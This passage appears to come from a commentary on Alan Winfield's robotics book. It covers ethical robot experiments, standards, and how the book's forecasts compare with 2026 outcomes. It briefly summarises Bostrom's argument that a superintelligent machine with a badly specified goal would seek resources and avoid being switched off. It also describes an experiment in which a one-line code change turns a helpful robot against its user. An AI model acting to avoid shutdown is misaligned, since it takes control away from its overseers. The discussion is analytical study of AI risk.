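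Even consequences are hard to predict once they go beyond bumps and falls. Dennis and Fisher (2018) point out in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that a simulation can estimate whether someone will be hurt, but not whether the robot is interfering with their freedom. They give the example of a person who smokes at home. A robot that always chose the least dangerous outcome for that person would presumably take the cigarettes away. They think the robot should check that the smoker knows the risks and then not interfere.

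Winfield was optimistic at first. He argued in Robohub's *Ethical robots* that it was "surprisingly easy" to extend a robot's safety system to ethical behaviour, and thought the benefits far outweighed the dangers. He and his colleague Dieter Vanderelst later put all three of Asimov's laws into a humanoid robot called NAO. Nallur found the design extremely fragile because it depended entirely on the numbers used to rate how bad each outcome was. A typing error in those numbers could reverse the robot's priorities.

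Vanderelst and Winfield showed in 2018 that someone could also do this on purpose. In their experiment, a person had to choose between two buttons, and a robot that could predict the person's choice waved its arms if they were heading for the wrong one. Changing one line of code made the robot competitive instead of helpful, and another change to that line made it aggressive. The prediction software stayed the same throughout, since the predictions a robot needs to protect someone can also be used to work against them.

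In the Robohub article *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, Winfield seriously doubted the wisdom of building ethical decisions into driverless cars and other machines on which lives depend, because "unscrupulous actors" might tamper with a robot's ethics. Two years earlier, he had thought the benefits of ethical robots outweighed the risks.

The experiment only partly supports him. An attacker who can rewrite a driverless car's code can make it dangerous by disabling the brakes, whether or not the car has any ethics. The consequence engine adds the ability to harm people more cleverly, which matters more for a robot that advises or persuades people than for a car. Removing the engine would also mean that the robot no longer stops people from walking into the hole.

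### Standards

Winfield has since put much of his effort into rules for people. According to Elektor, the Principles led to a British standard, BS 8611. Published in 2016, it is a guide to the ethical design and use of robots, and Winfield was in the group that drafted it. According to UWE Bristol, he also chaired the group behind IEEE 7001-2021, an international standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, and has been working on a British standard for sustainable robotics.

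Transparency here means being able to find out why a machine did what it did. Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box", a recorder like an aircraft's, which would let investigators reconstruct a robot's decisions after an accident. The team had to work out from videos why the dithering e-puck had failed. Such a recorder, logging the robot's scores every half a second, would have shown it switching from one rescue to the other.

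Winfield has pressed for similar rules for AI. He had lobbied for mandatory incident reporting, and was especially pleased that the call to action from a February 2025 conference on safe and ethical AI in Paris included it. He was still arguing for standards in March 2026, when he discussed new ones for ethics and transparency on Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 148* (2026).

In his Cranfield talk, Winfield said he puts robot ethics first, meaning ethics for the people who make and use robots, because it is urgent: the applications are already arriving. He described machine ethics, meaning ethics for the robots themselves, as still basic research, and he knew of no ethical robot in real-world use.

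### Is AI itself a threat?

Winfield has long been sceptical of the fear that a superintelligent machine could destroy humanity. He wrote about it for the Guardian in 2014, the year the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that AI could end the human race. In a talk to the Swindon Science Cafe in June 2025, Winfield asked whether AI itself posed an existential threat and answered, "No. I fear human stupidity much more than artificial intelligence."

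He told the audience that he worried about more down-to-earth things, including the energy and water that AI consumes, the badly paid workers who label its data and screen violent content, and its usefulness to criminals. In an earlier debate, *Does AI pose a threat to society?*, he had said that an even bigger question than jobs was how everyone could share the wealth that robots and AI create.

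These harms are real, but they don't count against the larger fear, because a technology can do damage now and more damage later. He also presented the people who hold that fear as the latest audience for an old story, running from the golem to Frankenstein's monster and the film *The Matrix*, in which "man plays god and then things go horribly wrong". That description doesn't count against the fear either, because people may believe something for a poor reason and still be right.

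The case for taking the risk seriously goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, whom Floridi, a sceptic himself, quotes in *Should we be afraid of AI?* Good imagined a machine that could outdo people at every intellectual task, including designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would be left far behind. People would never need to invent anything else, as long as the machine was "docile" enough to explain how they could control it.

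The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which Brundage (2015) reviewed in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, explains why a superintelligent machine might not be docile. Its makers could specify its goal badly. Whatever the goal, the machine would be more likely to reach it if it had more resources and nobody switched it off. It could therefore come into conflict with people without hating them or wanting power for its own sake.

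This is very close to the golem in chapter 1, which does harm because it obeys. Winfield gave a modern example in the Swindon talk. Researchers trained a neural network on pictures of wolves, and it then labelled a bear as a wolf. All the wolves had been standing in snow, so the network had learned to recognise snow, and the bear was standing in snow too. The researchers got what they asked for but not what they wanted. On this view, a foolish instruction does more damage when a more capable machine carries it out, so there is no need to choose between fearing human stupidity and fearing artificial intelligence.

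Good's premise about ability looks more plausible than it did in 2014, because Levent Alpöge has since proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Mathematics is only one field, and the proof isn't evidence that an AI would pursue a harmful goal or resist being switched off. But anyone who dismissed the risk because machines would never match people at the hardest intellectual work now needs a different reason.

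Winfield's own work also makes a flat "no" harder to defend. He and Vanderelst had to change only one line of code to turn a helpful robot against the person it was helping, and this made him doubt whether anyone should build such robots. The same worry applies to a more capable system, whether the change is malicious or accidental.

In the Swindon talk, Winfield also described the physicist Max Tegmark's proposal that the United States and China stop their companies from building artificial general intelligence and allow only AI that is a safe tool. He thought Tegmark's promise of prosperity rather optimistic. Yet the proposal resembles Bryson's defence of the Principles, in which robots are tools because people have decided to build them that way.

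## What future did the book forecast, and what has happened since?

Winfield's book starts with a failed forecast: people once expected to have robot butlers by the turn of the century. In the preface, he predicted that by 2020 many households would have one or more robots, perhaps a driverless car, several cleaning robots and an educational or entertainment robot. He thought a gardening robot might follow some years later, and companion robots with limited functions could be a reality by 2025, if not commonplace.

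| Forecast | Expected | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning robots in many households | By 2020 | True if "many" means millions, false if it means most |
| Perhaps a driverless car | By 2020 | Came in another form, as a taxi; private sales are only beginning |
| An educational or entertainment robot | By 2020 | True of some homes, but much rarer than cleaning robots |
| A gardening robot | Some years after 2020 | Mowers came early; a robot that can do the rest of the gardening hasn't come |
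| Limited-function companions | By 2025 | True, mostly as robot pets and talking devices |

Winfield hedges most of these forecasts with words like "perhaps", "might" and "could", which makes them almost impossible to disprove, so it is more useful to ask how close each one came.

### In the house and garden

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, surveys robot makers every year. According to IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), manufacturers sold almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, 37% more than in 2024. Domestic robots, which do housework, made up 97% of consumer robot sales in 2024, according to IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025).

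The 37% growth in the later report implies sales of about 25 million in 2024, but the figure in the earlier report was only 20.1 million. The sample of manufacturers changes from year to year, and IFR strongly discourages comparing its reports. IFR also doesn't scale the figures up to the whole industry, so actual sales are probably higher.

Even so, the figures allow a rough estimate of how many robot cleaners are in use. If every robot lasted five years and sales had been at the 2025 level throughout, the total would be about 170 million, or fewer than one for every ten of the world's two billion or more households. On this estimate, robot cleaners are common but most households don't have one. Winfield's phrase "many households" is loose enough to fit that outcome or much wider ownership. The forecast was also fairly safe, because the Roomba vacuum cleaner had been on sale since 2002.

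Educational robots are a much smaller business than domestic ones. IFR's *Contents WR 2025 Service Robots* (2025) divides consumer robots into those for domestic tasks, those for social interaction and education, and those for care at home. The last two classes together made up 3% of sales in 2024, or roughly 600,000 robots. But a household with a Lego Mindstorms kit, which Winfield uses as an illustration in chapter 2, already had an educational robot when the book came out.

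If Winfield's garden forecast meant a robot that mows, it had already come true when he made it, because the Swedish company Husqvarna launched a robot lawnmower in 1995, before the Roomba existed. IFR's *service robots see global growth boom* groups mowers with floor cleaners, so its total for domestic robots doesn't show how many gardens have a robot mower.

If Winfield meant a gardening robot that can tell a weed from a seedling, the nearest thing is probably Tertill, a small solar-powered weeder that its makers funded through Kickstarter in 2017. Tertill goes by height rather than recognising plants. It turns away from tall ones and cuts down short ones, so the gardener puts a guard around any seedling worth keeping. Like the robot vacuum cleaner, it can rely on one crude rule if a person first adds a little structure to its surroundings. Pruning a rose or picking ripe tomatoes would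 take much more.

### The driverless car

In October 2020, Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, but nobody could buy a driverless car that year. Winfield had predicted roughly when the technology would arrive, but he was wrong about who would own it.

Driverless taxis have since become an ordinary way to travel in parts of the United States. By September 2026, Waymo's service had reached 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). That month it completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California alone, 50% more than a year earlier (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

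Waymo's cars still need people. Remote staff helped them about four times per hundred rides between July and September. Hubbard found that the rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so the cars weren't becoming more independent, at least over those few months. Remote help of this kind is close to the "dynamic autonomy" that Winfield recommended in 2013.

It also helps explain why taxis came first. A taxi company chooses which streets its cars use, keeps staff ready to help them and can withdraw them from roads they handle badly. Waymo took its cars off California's freeways for more than two months in 2026. A private owner expects to drive anywhere and has no support staff to help the car.

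The first private sales come with most of the taxi company's restrictions. In November 2026 Tesla invited selected customers to buy the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, for $29,990. The car works only in areas where Tesla already runs taxis, and only while the owner pays $299 a month for the software, according to TechSpot's *Tesla is selling the Cybercab to private buyers* (2026). Tesla offered delivery in December but didn't guarantee it, and federal regulators hadn't yet decided whether the car could legally use public roads. Lambert's *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (2026) reports that Tesla now aims to allow unsupervised driving in its ordinary cars in the second quarter of 2027, again only inside its taxi zones.

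*Tensor показала личный автомобиль с автопилотом четвёртого уровня* (Darth Sahara, 2026) describes a more ambitious plan by the start-up Tensor to sell private owners a car that drives itself, comes when called and still lets the owner take the wheel. Tensor planned to deliver it in 2026. The car has 37 cameras, 11 radars and five lidars, which measure distance with lasers. The cost of so many sensors is harder to justify in a family car, which is parked most of the day, than in a taxi that carries paying passengers throughout the day.

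### Companions

Companion robots with limited functions already existed when the book came out in 2012, since Paro, the robot seal in chapter 4, was on sale before then. The forecast for 2025 could have failed only if such robots had disappeared. They haven't, and ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot for older people, went on sale in 2022.

These machines have improved more in how well they talk than in what they can do. The Conversation's *Could robots help tackle loneliness?* (2026) describes two British trials. West Berkshire Council has been trying robot pets in its care homes, and a social enterprise working with a branch of the charity Age UK offers older people conversation with AI-generated characters. Neither can help someone up after a fall, or wash or dress them. Technology is better at detecting a fall and alerting somebody, or at prompting a person to ring a friend.

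The AI characters run in an app, so they aren't robots by Winfield's definitions, but they provide some of the companionship he expected from machines with bodies. Robots that give physical care are still rare. IFR recorded sales of 536 robots for care at home in 2024, and explained that these robots have to work in less structured surroundings and meet higher standards of safety and reliability.

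### Three imagined machines

In Chapter 6, Winfield looks further ahead by imagining three systems that nobody could build in 2012: a robot that does planetary science by itself, a swarm of micro-robots that work inside the body, and a humanoid companion. For each, he asks which technical problems engineers would have to solve first. Readers can then judge how close each machine is by checking how many of those problems remain.

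A robot scientist on Mars would have to reach places safely, notice what was worth studying and decide what to investigate next. It couldn't rely on a driver on Earth, because a radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to travel each way. Winfield classed the rovers of his day as tele-operated, but NASA's Perseverance, which landed in 2021, does much of its own driving. People give it a destination, and it maps the ground ahead with its cameras and steers around rocks. Vandi Verma and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory reported in 2023 that its navigation software had assessed the route for 88% of the 17.7 kilometres it covered in its first Martian year. The older rover Opportunity covered 2.4 kilometres that way in 14 years.

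Perseverance can also choose some of its own targets. Its software searches a picture for rocks with features that scientists have specified as interesting, then points an instrument at the best match. In Winfield's terms, the rover has control autonomy, but it would need more than that to be a scientist.

The medical swarm is much further off, mainly because a robot small enough to travel through blood vessels has hardly any room for a battery, a motor or a computer. Researchers usually keep all three outside the body. In 2025 a team at ETH Zurich described a tiny gel capsule that carries a drug and iron oxide particles. External magnets pull it through the vessels while doctors follow it on X-ray, and a rapidly changing magnetic field then warms the capsule until it dissolves and releases the drug. The team tested it in pigs and a sheep. In people, doctors have used magnets to steer swallowed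 cameras around the stomach, but the cameras are the size of a large pill.

Such a capsule doesn't sense or decide anything, so it meets none of Winfield's definitions of a robot. It would also be hard to make a swarm of these capsules, because a magnetic field pulls on every capsule in it at once, making it difficult to steer them in different directions. The medical robots that hospitals are buying are large machines controlled by surgeons. IFR counted 8,400 surgical robots sold in 2025, up 57%.

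Humanoids are at least on the market. IFR puts sales of full-size humanoids (taller than 140 centimetres) at about 7,000 in 2025, but adds that most do specialised work and often need a person to control them remotely. The company 1X makes NEO, a humanoid for the home. *Stationary folding robot first*, investor research from Sacra, gives its price as $20,000, or $499 a month, with deliveries in 2026. When 1X began taking orders in 2025, it said a remote operator could guide NEO through chores it hadn't learned. Someone who buys it as a robot butler may therefore sometimes have a remote operator controlling it who can see inside their home.

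A companion robot would also have to run all day and understand its owner. Most humanoids run for between 90 minutes and five hours on a charge, according to The Conversation. It also cites a review which found that systems that read emotions from faces performed worst on older faces, a problem for a robot that might look after elderly people.

### The laundry

Wai-keung Fung, a roboticist at Cardiff Metropolitan University, proposes doing the laundry as a simple test for a household humanoid. In The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026), which Robohub republished in October, Fung points out that a robot called Tiangong Ultra has run 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt. But no robot can yet reliably do the whole job of laundry, which means carrying the basket, sorting the clothes, loading and emptying the machine, and then hanging, ironing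 and folding.

A running track is about as structured as a place can be, since the robot's destination is set in advance and doesn't move. Clothes are far less predictable. Six numbers describe a mug's position and orientation, and they stay the same until something moves it, but a T-shirt can crumple in endless ways, with a sleeve inside out or trapped under a towel, and lifting one corner moves the rest.

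The journalist Stern watched a robot take two to three minutes to fold each shirt. It spent most of that time on the hard part, getting the shirt flat, because every shirt landed differently and the robot had to identify the collar and sleeves. After that, the folding went smoothly. This fits what Winfield says about factories, since a flat shirt in a known position is like a part on an assembly line.

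One robot's skill at folding laundry doesn't simply transfer to another. A laundry machine with rigid arms and an overhead camera can reach across a table without risk of falling over, but a humanoid has to shift its hips and feet to keep its balance. Fung thinks some knowledge carries over, such as what a shirt looks like and where its shoulders are likely to be. The Open X-Embodiment project is trying to use this by pooling more than a million recorded movements from 22 types of robot.

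Other developers are collecting examples from people. IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Robots in society, business and culture* (2026) describes women in Rajasthan who earn money by wearing cameras on their heads while they cook, clean and fold clothes. An Indian news outlet extrapolated that 20,000 to 30,000 people in the country might be doing this work. The videos show real, cluttered homes, which are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. But they show human hands, so the correspondence problem arises again.

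### Problems or dates?

Readers can learn more from Winfield's method in chapter 6 than from a date, because a forecast like his robot planetary scientist can be partly right. Rovers now drive well by themselves and choose rocks from a description, but people still handle the scientific questions. The forecast of a household driverless car by 2020 failed, and the date alone doesn't show whether the cars couldn't see, couldn't steer or cost too much.

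That only works if the problems are stated precisely enough to tell when someone has solved them. "Handling household objects" is too vague for that. Google DeepMind's newest model succeeds with a hanging cup three times in four, and readers might disagree about whether that makes the problem nearly solved or the robot hopeless.

A list of problems also encourages people to expect a separate solution to each, which has proved to be the method's greatest weakness. Large AI models trained mainly on text and pictures have improved conversation, object recognition and action planning all at once, although these look like three separate problems in building a humanoid companion. The same models can now control robot arms they weren't designed for. In December 2025, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used one such model, Anthropic's Claude, to plan two of the Perseverance rover's drives on Mars, work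 that human planners normally do. Engineers checked the plans in simulation before sending them.

The effect has been very uneven. It is largest for the companion, where Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* argues that the main obstacle is a lack of physical intuition rather than of hardware. Better models may supply some of that intuition, but they don't increase a battery's capacity, and they do very little for a capsule that magnets have to pull through an artery. A list of separate physical problems is still a good guide to what stands in the way of the medical swarm.

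The preface's forecasts were about what machines people would have at home, which depends on more than solving the technical problems. IFR lists other obstacles to humanoids, including missing safety standards, the cost of training and maintenance, and the lack of a strong business case. The Cybercab has been carrying passengers in Austin since September 2026, but whether a family can keep one in the garage now depends on regulators, the monthly fee and where the family lives.
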